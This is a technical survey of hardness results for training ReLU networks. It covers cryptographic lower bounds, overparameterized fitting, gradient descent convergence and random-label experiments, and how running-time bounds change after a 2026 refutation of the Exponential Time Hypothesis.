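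Each output bit becomes the label of an example whose input encodes the positions. If the bits come from the generator, a small network with the seed built into its weights fits all the labels, so a learner can predict further bits. If the bits are truly random, every predictor gets about half of the further bits wrong. Testing the learner's predictions would therefore break the generator. The test does not depend on the predictor's form, so the argument covers improper learners.

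Daniely and Vardi obtain a lower bound of order $d^{\beta k}$, for some constant $\beta>0$, for networks with one hidden layer of $k$ units, where $k$ is constant, and an arbitrary distribution on inputs of zeros and ones. The bound requires a stronger assumption about one particular generator. An existing conjecture about that generator would allow $\beta=1/21$. The exponent would still grow in proportion to $k$, but 42 units would give only $d^2$.

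For Gaussian inputs, the reduction also replaces each bit with a Gaussian number whose sign encodes the bit. A ReLU network cannot compute the sign exactly, because its output is continuous and the sign jumps at zero. Daniely and Vardi's network therefore outputs 0 when some coordinate is too close to zero. The reduction can calculate this modified label from the original one without knowing the seed. The resulting theorem covers networks with three layers of ReLUs, counting the output unit.

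Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the depth needed for hardness to two hidden layers. They assumed that learning with rounding is hard. This is the problem of distinguishing random numbers from rounded inner products with a secret vector, computed modulo a whole number. They also proved, without any assumption, that no SQ algorithm learns these networks with polynomially many queries of reasonable tolerance, even if the queries can use the labels in any way.

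This is consistent with the 2020 algorithm, which requires networks without biases and takes time exponential in the number of units. In the hard networks, the number of units grows polynomially with $d$.

### Periodic functions and lattices

For a single hidden layer, the hard functions oscillate rapidly in one unknown direction. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, consider labels

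$$y=\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x)+\text{noise},\qquad \gamma\ge2\sqrt d ,$$

where $w$ is an unknown vector of length 1. With 100 inputs and $\gamma=20$, the cosine completes a full cycle whenever $w\cdot x$ changes by 0.05. An estimate of $w$ that is only roughly right therefore gives useless predictions.

The assumption concerns lattices. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. Most cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a quantum one, can always approximate the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a factor polynomial in $d$. If they are right, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than a constant prediction when an adversary may change each label by an amount as small as $1/d^c$, for any fixed $c$.

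The hardness depends on the noise. Inverting the cosine gives $\gamma\,w\cdot x$ up to a sign and an unknown whole number. If the noise is exponentially small, an algorithm for finding short lattice vectors can recover these whole numbers from only $d+1$ examples, and solving linear equations then gives $w$. This method takes polynomial time, even though SQ algorithms fail on the same functions, so SQ bounds alone cannot show that a problem is hard for all algorithms.

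A ReLU network can only approximate a cosine, and the approximation error acts like adversarial noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) avoids this by using a periodic function, such as a zigzag, that a ReLU network can match exactly on a long interval. A zigzag needs one ReLU per bend, and about $\sqrt{d\log d}$ bends are enough because $w\cdot x$ is almost always smaller than a multiple of $\sqrt{\log d}$. The theorem applies when $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$, which is about 300 for $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants. The noise can be Gaussian, with variance as small as $1/d^c$.

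All the results in this table cover improper learners:

| Source | Network | Inputs | Noise | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | one hidden layer, constant $k$ | any distribution on bits | none | one particular local generator |
| Daniely and Vardi | three layers of ReLUs | Gaussian | none | local generators exist |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | two hidden layers | Gaussian | none | learning with rounding |
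| Song and colleagues | one cosine unit | Gaussian | small, adversarial | worst-case lattice problem |
| Li and colleagues | one hidden layer, $k$ above $\sqrt{d\log d}$ | Gaussian | small, Gaussian | worst-case lattice problem |

These assumptions exclude polynomial-time or quasipolynomial-time attacks, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself contradict them.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026) shows that, if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks with two hidden layers to a squared error of even $1/100$, even when the data are noise-free and the inputs are uniform over a finite grid. Diakonikolas and colleagues list as an open question whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of both signs when the inputs are Gaussian.

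Even a single unit can be hard to learn from random inputs when the labels are arbitrary. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, proved this for a threshold unit whose hyperplane passes through the origin, assuming that a standard lattice-based problem is hard. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, showed that most networks with one hidden layer and random weights are also hard to learn if the inputs may have any distribution.

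### Predicting new labels and fitting given ones

A proper learner that works for every distribution can also solve the fitting problem. The algorithms for Gaussian inputs work for only one distribution, and most of them are improper, so NP-hardness of fitting does not rule them out. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether two ReLUs with output weights $+1$ can fit a given data set, yet Diakonikolas and colleagues learn positive networks of any size from Gaussian inputs in polynomial time. Their algorithm is not guaranteed to work on the colouring data used in the hardness proof.

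The implication in the other direction is more useful. Suppose an algorithm could always fit a network with bounded weights to Gaussian inputs labeled by a hidden network of the same kind. With enough examples, the fitted network would also predict new labels well, for the same reason that training on a sample works in the approximation algorithms, so the fitting algorithm would be a learner. If learning with rounding is hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably fit two-hidden-layer networks to random Gaussian inputs, even when the labels come from such a network.

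Unlike the NP-hardness proofs, this argument does not need specially placed data points, but it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and the number of hidden units must grow with $d$. It also applies when the fitted network is larger than the hidden network, as long as there are enough examples for a good fit to guarantee good predictions.

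## Networks larger than the data require

The hardness proofs assume a fixed number of hidden units, smaller than the number of data points. Engineers often choose networks with far more weights than training examples, and gradient descent then usually brings the training error close to zero. This is consistent with the proofs, because fitting a data set becomes easy once the network is large enough.

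### Fitting any labels with n units

Suppose the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are all different. Pick a random direction $v$ and project every input onto it, which gives the numbers $t_i=v\cdot x_i$. Two inputs have the same projection only if $v$ is exactly perpendicular to the line between them, and the chance of that is zero. Number the points so that $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_n$. The problem is now one-dimensional, and joining the dots solves it:

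$$\phi(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\,[v\cdot x-b_j]_+,\qquad b_1<t_1,\quad b_j=t_{j-1}\ \text{ for } j\ge2 .$$

Unit $j$ outputs zero at the first $j-1$ points. We can therefore choose $c_1$ to fit the first label, then $c_2$ to fit the second without changing the network's output at the first point, and so on.

For example, suppose three inputs project to 0, 1 and 2 and have the labels 0, 1 and 0. The first label is 0, so $c_1=0$. The second unit starts to rise at 0 and needs a slope of 1 to reach the second label. On its own it would output 2 at the third point, so the third unit, which starts at 1, gets the weight $-2$. With $t=v\cdot x$, the network is

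$$[t]_+-2\,[t-1]_+ ,$$

and it fits all three points however many dimensions the inputs have.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used this kind of construction to show that $2n+d$ weights are enough to fit any labels. Boob and colleagues used the same projection in a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for networks with a ReLU at the output. For 1000 points in 20 dimensions, the projections take 20,000 multiplications, whereas enumeration covers more than $10^{40}$ dichotomies for a single ReLU.

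The construction does not help solve the NP-hard problems behind the reductions. In the planar example with one clause, the question is whether 16 ReLUs can fit 137 points. With 137 ReLUs, one per point, a fit always exists. The same holds for larger formulas with one ReLU per point, whether or not they have a solution.

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, pointed out that with at least $n$ hidden units, even random first-layer weights should normally make the hidden outputs at the $n$ points linearly independent. Output weights that fit the labels can then be found by solving linear equations. Livni et al. warned that networks this large "will overfit in any reasonable scenario", but suggested that the computation needed for training might fall gradually as networks grow.

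The projection network, for example, fits the training data, but there is no reason to expect it to predict well on new inputs. Its output depends only on an input's position along one random direction, so it gives almost the same output for two very different inputs with similar projections.

### Between the smallest sufficient size and n

In 2018 Boob and colleagues proposed research on networks with between two and $n$ hidden units. Fitting is now known to be hard for some of these sizes. The planar reduction by Froese and Hertrich uses eight to ten data points per ReLU, so fitting can be NP-hard even when $k$ is about a tenth of $n$.

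Other sizes are easy if the data are in general position, with at most $d$ points on any hyperplane. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues observed in 2020 that about $4n/d$ ReLUs can then fit any labels. Divide the data into groups of $d$ points. For each group, find the linear function $h$ (with a constant term) that is zero at all $d$ points, and another, $g$, that equals the label at each of them. Four ReLUs then fit the group:

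$$\tfrac1\rho\Big([h+\tau+\rho g]_+-[h+\tau]_+-[h-\tau+\rho g]_++[h-\tau]_+\Big).$$

At a point in the group, $h=0$. If $\tau$ is positive and $\rho$ is much smaller, the first two terms differ by $\rho g$, the last two are zero, and the result is the label. Every other data point lies off the hyperplane $h=0$, so if $\tau$ is small enough, the four ReLUs there are either all inactive or all active and cancel. Each group's network therefore outputs zero at every data point outside the group, and we can add the networks together to fit all the data. For 1000 points in 20 dimensions, this takes 200 units instead of 1000.

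This number is close to the smallest that works for arbitrary labels, because $k$ units have only about $kd$ weights and generally cannot fit many more than $kd$ unrelated labels. But some labels need far fewer units, and the hard problem is finding a network that small. The data in the clique reduction are also not in general position, since each midpoint lies on a line with two other data points.

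Small fits are also hard to find for some kinds of hidden network because the cryptographic assumptions rule out efficient improper learners for them. With enough data, an algorithm that efficiently fitted a somewhat larger network, of a size independent of $n$, to the labels of a small hidden one would be such a learner. In these cases, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fit only if the network is large enough to fit the data without predicting well.

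### Gradient descent on wide networks

The constructions above choose the weights directly, whereas engineers use gradient descent. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that it also reaches a perfect fit if the network is wide enough. Their theorem has these conditions:

- every input has length 1, no two inputs are parallel, and the labels are bounded
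- the first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers
- the output weights are random signs divided by $\sqrt k$, and training does not change them
- the number of hidden units $k$ is at least a constant times $n^6/(\lambda^4\delta^3)$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every step with a suitable step size $\eta$ then multiplies the total squared error by at most $1-\eta\lambda/2$, so the error shrinks exponentially towards zero.

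The number $\lambda$ measures how different the inputs are from one another. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the $n\times n$ matrix with entries

$$H_{ij}=(x_i\cdot x_j)\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{ij}}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_j$. The fraction is the probability that a random unit is active at both points. For two perpendicular inputs, $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If the angle between them is only 0.1 radians, about six degrees, $\lambda$ falls to 0.018 and the required width rises by a factor of about 550,000. So the width is polynomial in $n$ only if $\lambda$ is not too small.

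The matrix governs training because changing the weights to correct one prediction also changes the others, and $H$ describes by how much. If $u$ is the list of predictions and $y$ the list of labels, then for very small steps

$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u),$$

where $H(t)$ depends only on the inputs and on which units are active at each of them. In a wide network, each unit has to contribute only a tiny part of the correction, so its weights move a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt k$. Few units switch between active and inactive, and $H(t)$ stays close to $H$. As long as no unit switches, the predictions are linear in the weights and the loss is convex. Enumeration has to search for the right dichotomies, but a wide network starts with so many random ones that it can fit the labels almost without changing them.

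For 1000 points, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$, far more units than any real network has. Du and colleagues expected better proofs to require fewer units. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) compares several such improvements for inputs drawn at random from a sphere, with arbitrary labels, and adds a better one. The table shows the widths these results require for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions when gradient descent trains only the first layer, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

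| Result | Units required | $n=10{,}000$, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $n^6$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Song and Yang, 2019 | $n^4/d^2$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020 | $n^4/d^3$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Razborov | the larger of $n$ and $(n/d)^4$ | $10^{8}$ |
| Minimum from counting weights | $n/d$ | $100$ |

The best proven bound in the table is still a million times the minimum. In Razborov's experiments on synthetic data, gradient descent did much better than the proofs guarantee, and he concluded that theorists might be able to lower the bound almost to the minimum.

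Much smaller networks are enough when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that about $4\log(n/\varepsilon)$ units then suffice with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which is 47 units for 1000 points and $\varepsilon=0.01$. Each data point needs at least one unit that is active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random unit meets both conditions with probability $\tfrac14$, so all 47 fail at a given point with probability $(3/4)^{47}$, about one in 700,000. The proof shows that once a point has such a unit, it always keeps one.

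Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular only if $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, around a million dimensions for 1000 points. The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps and that each unit's output weight starts at least as large as the length of its weight vector. PyTorch's default settings do not ensure this condition on the starting weights. Dana and colleagues note that if the inputs are highly correlated, the units can all turn towards the same direction early in training and then never fit the data.

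This result explains more about gradient descent than about computational hardness. When $d\ge n$ and the inputs are linearly independent, solving a system of linear equations gives a linear function $w\cdot x$ that fits all the labels. Two ReLUs can compute this function because $w\cdot x=[w\cdot x]_+-[-w\cdot x]_+$. The hard data sets have more points than dimensions.

The labels matter too. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) shows that for classification, where the output only has to have the correct sign, a width that grows like a power of $\log n$ is enough. The proof assumes that the classes are separated by a certain margin, which is typically much smaller for random labels than for true ones.

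Razborov reports a common objection to theorems in which the units' weights barely change, which is that such a network learns no useful features of the data, so the theory may be irrelevant to practice. He thought the objection partly justified but noted that there were few proofs of convergence outside this regime. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) gives one. It shows that when the labels come from a certain hidden network with perpendicular weight vectors, gradient descent on an oversized network reaches a lower prediction error than any method that uses fixed features and polynomially many examples.

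### Experiments on network size

Researchers had noticed in practice that larger networks are easier to train. Livni and colleagues tested this in 2014 by using a random network of 60 hidden ReLUs to label random inputs in 150 dimensions. They trained new networks of 60, 120, 240 and 480 units on these data. All four sizes can fit the data perfectly, but stochastic gradient descent converged much faster on the larger ones.

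*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) measured how often gradient descent gets stuck. The hidden networks are sums of ReLUs with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. Safran and Shamir trained networks of up to 20 units on the exact average loss instead of a finite data set, using 1000 random starts for each combination of sizes. They then used exact arithmetic to confirm that the points where training stopped were close to local minima with a loss above zero.

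| Units in the hidden network | Runs stuck with the same number of units | Runs stuck with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

No run with two or more extra units got stuck, but the experiments covered only hidden networks of up to 18 units. The rapid rise in the last column suggests that larger hidden networks may need more than two extra units.

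In the local minimum with six units, five of them nearly match five of the hidden ones, but each also tilts towards the sixth hidden direction, so together they partly compensate for the missing unit. The remaining unit points roughly opposite to that direction, and no small change to the weights reduces the loss. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later proved that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of such minima into saddle points, from which the loss decreases in some direction.

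These failures show a weakness of gradient descent at the exact size, not computational hardness. The hidden networks have positive output weights and Gaussian inputs, and the 2026 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues learns such networks in polynomial time.

### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much large networks can fit by replacing the labels of real images with random ones. Their main data set, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. A convolutional network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels without any change to the training settings. It classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% training accuracy and classified between 86% and 89% of new images correctly.

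A simpler network, with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLUs, fitted 99.3% of the random labels. It had only about one unit per hundred images, but 24 weights per image, because each image has 2352 numbers. So gradient descent can fit arbitrary labels in practice with far fewer than $n$ units, at least for classification. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

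Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. This makes it unlikely that training succeeds only because real labels follow simple patterns. But the images were real, and the networks were large compared with the data. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and on CIFAR10 they started to converge sooner than with random labels on real images. Zhang and colleagues suggested that random images may be easier to tell apart. The theorems for wide networks likewise require inputs that are not too similar.

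### The dispute over practical relevance

One response is that the hardness results concern networks too small to matter in practice. A theorem about two ReLUs doesn't restrict an engineer who can use two thousand, and in Safran and Shamir's experiments even two extra units were enough. The random-label experiments support this view, since training succeeded even without any helpful pattern in the labels. On this view, NP-hardness comes from requiring the smallest possible network, which hardly anyone needs.

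The opposing view is that network size is often limited, because a network may have to fit in a phone's memory, respond quickly or be simple enough for a person to check. Training a large network and shrinking it afterwards does not avoid the problem in general, because minimising the number of units is itself NP-hard. Training is also usually meant to produce a network that predicts new labels, which the networks that fitted random labels perfectly could not do.

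The two sides accept the same theorems. The first is right that NP-hardness gives no reason to expect gradient descent to fail on a network with many more weights than data points. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, there are cases where such a network can fit the training labels even though no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict the labels of new data.

The second view's weak point is that the proofs do not show that training a small network on real data is hard. Even a network small enough to run on a phone can have many more units than the networks in most of the proofs.

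Neither view explains why large networks predict well on real data. The classical explanation is that a network with limited flexibility cannot fit many points by accident, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this explanation cannot apply to networks that fit random labels, since they are flexible enough to fit anything.

Part of the answer may be that training methods tend to reach some perfect fits rather than others. For linear models, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues computed the corresponding fit for a kernel method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by solving one system of linear equations. It misclassified only 1.2% of new digits. But the norm did not predict accuracy. When the images were preprocessed differently,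 the error fell to 0.6% even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

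## The running-time bounds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026

The strongest lower bounds on training time, including the one that makes the exponent of $n$ proportional to $d$, assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT faster than ETH allows, and Anthropic published another soon afterwards. Training results that rest on weaker assumptions are unaffected. The others need a new assumption, and most can be proved from one if their conclusions are weakened slightly.

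### The 3-SAT algorithms

For formulas with $v$ variables, both algorithms run in time

$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})},$$

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Under ETH, the exponent would have to be at least $cv$ for some constant $c>0$. Here the exponent divided by $v$ tends to zero, so it eventually falls below every such bound. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

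Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies formalised their results in the proof checker Lean. Other researchers soon found simpler proofs, including an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$" together have five satisfying assignments. We can count them by scoring each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, multiplying the scores, and adding the products over all eight assignments. The clauses share $x_2$, so we can't count the satisfying assignments of each clause separately and multiply.

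We now replace $x_2$ in the second clause with the mixture $(1-T)x_2+Tx_3$, where $T$ is a number we can choose. The total becomes $5-2T$. At $T=1$ the second clause contains only $x_3$, so the formula splits into two independent parts, one with three satisfying assignments and the other with one, and the total is $3\times1=3$. Since the total falls by 2 for each unit of $T$, we can work back from 3 at $T=1$ to the true count of 5 at $T=0$.

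For larger formulas, the total is a polynomial of higher degree in $T$. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and several of its derivatives at points where the formula nearly splits, then uses them to reconstruct the polynomial's value at zero. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Neither method helps with formulas of realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 decimal digits, so no computer could store an input that large. Dias and Lima asked when the proven running time falls below the $2^v$ steps of exhaustive search on $v$ variables. If the constant hidden in the exponent were only 3, the formula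 would need about $10^{126}$ variables. With the constants they extracted from the proof, and a bounded number of clauses per variable, the size of the formula must be a number with more than a billion binary digits.

### NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness

The NP-hardness results assume only P ≠ NP, so an algorithm with a running time of $2^{v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v}}$, which is far from polynomial, does not affect them. It is still NP-hard to train one ReLU on noisy data, to fit two ReLUs to realizable data, and to fit a network of unlimited size to points in the plane. The algorithm also does not affect the inapproximability results proved by reduction from NP-hard problems. The ∃ℝ-completeness of training with two outputs needs no assumption, because it only states that two kinds of problem reduce to each other.

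The W[1]-hardness results assume FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies this assumption, so refuting ETH removes one argument for it but does not disprove it. Explaining why requires a more flexible version of the reduction from 3-SAT to clique.

The original reduction used one clique member for each clause. To get a smaller clique, divide the $m$ clauses into $q$ groups. The clauses of one group mention at most $3m/q$ variables. Draw a vertex for each assignment to those variables that makes all the group's clauses true, and join two vertices from different groups if they agree on every variable they share. A clique with one vertex from each group then gives a satisfying assignment, and the other way round. The graph has at most

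$$N=q\cdot2^{3m/q}$$

vertices. Twelve clauses in four groups of three, for example, give a clique size of 4 and at most $4\cdot2^9=2048$ vertices. Fewer groups mean a smaller clique in a much larger graph.

The class M[1] describes what this reduction achieves. It consists of the problems that reduce in FPT time to a padded version of 3-SAT. The input is a formula with $v$ variables, padded with blanks to length $\ell$, and the parameter is $p=v/\log_2\ell$, rounded up. Trying all assignments takes $2^v\le\ell^{\,p}$ steps, so the problem is in XP, like clique. If the number of clauses is proportional to $v$, using a suitable multiple of $p$ groups gives each group at most $\ell$ vertices of the graph. The padded problem therefore reduces to clique, so M[1] is contained in W[1].

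With the new algorithms, the padded problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Write their running time as $2^{v/g(v)}$, where $g(v)$ grows without limit, and distinguish two cases:

- If $g(v)\ge p$, the running time is at most $2^{v/p}\le\ell$.
- If $g(v)<p$, then $v$ is smaller than some bound that depends only on $p$, and so is the running time.

The new algorithms imply that FPT = M[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH that these algorithms also refute. That version rules out only algorithms for which one can compute how large the input must be for a given saving. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum compare it with other versions in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*.

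The collapse does not extend to W[1], because the reduction goes from padded 3-SAT to clique, and a faster clique algorithm would require a reduction in the opposite direction. The direct attempt at one fails because it adds too many variables. To look for a clique of size 10 among 1000 vertices, we can encode each chosen vertex in 10 bits, for 100 variables in total. Each clause that forbids a pair of non-neighbours then has 20 literals, and splitting it into clauses of three literals requires 17 new variables. If half of all pairs are non-neighbours, there are 22.5 million such clauses and about 380 million new variables, so a 3-SAT algorithm is far slower on this formula than a search through the original 100 bits.

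Unless FPT = W[1], the exponent of $n$ in the running time must still grow with $d$, both for training one ReLU on noisy data and for fitting data perfectly with four ReLUs.

### The exponent proportional to d

The stronger bound, that no algorithm trains one ReLU in time $f(d)\cdot n^{o(d)}$, came from a corresponding bound for clique, which followed from ETH by the same grouping. Suppose an algorithm could find cliques in time $f(q)\cdot N^{o(q)}$. By a standard technique called sparsification, we can assume that the formula has a number of clauses proportional to $v$. Let the number of groups $q$ increase so slowly with the size of the formula that $f(q)$ hardly matters. The main factor is then

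$$N^{o(q)}\approx2^{(3m/q)\cdot o(q)}=2^{o(m)},$$

so 3-SAT would have an algorithm with a running time of $2^{o(v)}$. Before October 2026 this contradicted ETH. Now such algorithms exist, and the contradiction has gone.

The refutation of ETH leaves the training bound without a proof, but nobody has shown the bound to be false. A training algorithm that beat it would also find cliques in time $f(q)\cdot N^{o(q)}$, and the new 3-SAT algorithms provide no way to do this. FPT ≠ W[1] cannot replace ETH in the proof, because it does not rule out a clique algorithm that takes $N^{\sqrt q}$ steps.

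Szeider proposed a replacement, the $k\times k$ Clique Hypothesis, on 30 October. It concerns graphs whose vertices form an $r\times r$ grid, where we write $r$ because $k$ is the number of hidden units here. The problem is to decide whether such a graph has a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice takes about $r^r=2^{r\log_2r}$ steps, or $10^{200}$ when $r=100$. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves this problem in time $2^{o(r\log r)}$.

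As Molter reports, Szeider proved that this hypothesis rules out running times of $f(q)\cdot N^{o(q)}$ for clique. Grouping again gives the reason. Divide the rows into $q$ groups of $r/q$ rows each, and draw one vertex for every way to choose a clique member from each row of a group. There are at most $r^{r/q}$ ways per group, so

$$N\le q\cdot r^{r/q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N^{o(q)}\approx r^{o(r)}=2^{o(r\log r)} .$$

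If $q$ increases slowly enough with $r$, the factor $f(q)$ is again too small to matter, so a clique algorithm this fast would refute the hypothesis. Because the clique reduction produces data in $d=2q$ dimensions, the original training bound also holds again under the hypothesis.

The case for the hypothesis is weaker than the case for ETH once seemed. Until October it was a consequence of ETH, so theorists had no need to test it separately. It is now supported by the fact that the new methods don't seem to apply to it. Encoding the grid problem as a 3-SAT formula runs into the same difficulties as encoding clique. Szeider also considered applying OpenAI's network method directly to the grid. This gives a running time of $2^{o(r\log r)}$ only if non-neighbours occur in $o(r\sqrt{\log r})$ pairs of rows, but a grid has about $r^2/2$ pairs.

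### Faster algorithms for clique

In November 2026 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir published a faster algorithm for the clique problem. Earlier methods based on fast matrix multiplication took about $N^{\omega q/3}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. According to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), $\omega$ is at most $9/4$, so those methods take at most about $N^{0.75q}$ steps. That paper also gives algorithms for cliques in hypergraphs that reduce the exponent by a fixed fraction.

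All these running times have the form $N^{cq}$ for some constant $c$, and a smaller $c$ does not contradict a bound that excludes only $N^{o(q)}$. Brunner and colleagues point out that on an $r\times r$ grid, the faster algorithm changes only the constant in the exponent of $2^{\Theta(r\log r)}$, so it does not refute the $k\times k$ Clique Hypothesis either.

The constant limits what the clique reduction can prove about training. Through this reduction, a training algorithm that takes $n^{\alpha d}$ steps finds cliques in about $N^{10\alpha q}$ steps. This is faster than exhaustive search if $\alpha<0.1$, but faster than an $N^{0.75q}$-step algorithm only if $\alpha<0.075$. So even the best possible clique bound would now permit somewhat faster training, but still with an exponent proportional to $d$.

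### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

An older assumption survives the new algorithms. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on formulas of length $L$, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). It concerns only savings that reduce the exponent by a fixed power, and the new algorithms save less than that. Leaving out constants, the two kinds of exponent compare as follows:

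| Variables | New algorithms | An exponent of $v^{0.9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $0.71\,v$ | $0.25\,v$ |
| $10^{100}$ | $0.36\,v$ | $10^{-10}\,v$ |

Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to Weak ETH, the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $v$ variables in time $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$. Clauses of any length can be split into short ones with only a constant-factor increase in the formula's length. The harder part of the proof is to move from a formula's size $s$, the number of variables plus the number of clauses, to the number of variables alone, because a formula can have many more clauses than variables. For this they use a quantitative form of sparsification, which rewrites a formula as a list of $2^{O(v^{1-\delta})}$ formulas with $O(v^{1+C\delta})$ clauses each, where $C$ is a constant. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one formula on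 the list is.

For example, suppose $C=10$ and some algorithm solves formulas of size $s$ in time $2^{s^{0.9}}$. With $\delta=0.005$, the list would have about $2^{v^{0.995}}$ formulas, each with about $v^{1.05}$ clauses and solvable in time about $2^{v^{0.945}}$. The exponent of the total running time would still be smaller than $v$ by a factor of about $v^{0.005}$.

Brunner and colleagues do not discuss training, but their size version of SH combines with the clique reduction to give a bound on it. The following derivation is an inference from the two results, not a published theorem:

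1. Take a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ and divide its clauses into $q=s^c$ groups, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The resulting graph has $N\le s^c\cdot2^{3s^{1-c}}$ vertices.
2. Apply the clique reduction. The data have $d=2s^c$ dimensions, and the number of points $n$ is polynomial in $N$, so $\log n=O(s^{1-c})$.
3. Suppose an algorithm trains one ReLU in time $n^{O(d^{1-\varepsilon})}$. On these data its running time is

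$$2^{O(s^{1-c}\cdot s^{c(1-\varepsilon)})}=2^{O(s^{1-c\varepsilon})} .$$

Constructing the data takes only $2^{O(s^{1-c})}$ steps. Constructing the data and then training on it would solve 3-SAT with an exponent smaller than $s$ by a fixed power, which contradicts SH. For example, with $c=\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, training in $n^{\sqrt d}$ steps would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(s^{3/4})}$. So if SH holds, no algorithm can train one ReLU in $n^{\sqrt d}$ steps, or even in $n^{d^{0.99}}$.

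This bound is weaker than the old one in two ways. ETH excluded running times of $f(d)\cdot n^{o(d)}$ for every computable function $f$, because the number of groups could grow as slowly as necessary. Under SH the number of groups must be a power of $s$, since otherwise the saving is not a power either. A factor of $2^{d^a}$ does not affect the bound, because $c$ can be chosen smaller than $1/a$. But a factor such as $2^{2^d}$ would exceed the running time of exhaustive search, so SH does not exclude an algorithm that takes $2^{2^d}\cdot n^{\sqrt d}$ steps.

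SH also does not rule out logarithmic savings in the exponent. Training in $n^{d/\log d}$ steps would give a 3-SAT algorithm with an exponent of order $s/\log s$, which is consistent with SH. Such an algorithm would still be remarkable, because it would be faster than OpenAI's, whose exponent is of order $v/\sqrt{\log v}$ when the number of clauses is proportional to $v$.

Xiaoyu Li proposed sharper hypotheses in a note on what the refutation means for learning theory. According to Brunner and colleagues, each excludes running times of $2^{L/(\log L)^b}$ for a particular constant $b$. The new algorithms refute those with $b<\tfrac12$ and leave the others open. By the derivation above, the hypothesis with $b=\tfrac12$ would exclude training in $n^{d/(\log d)^{0.51}}$ steps.

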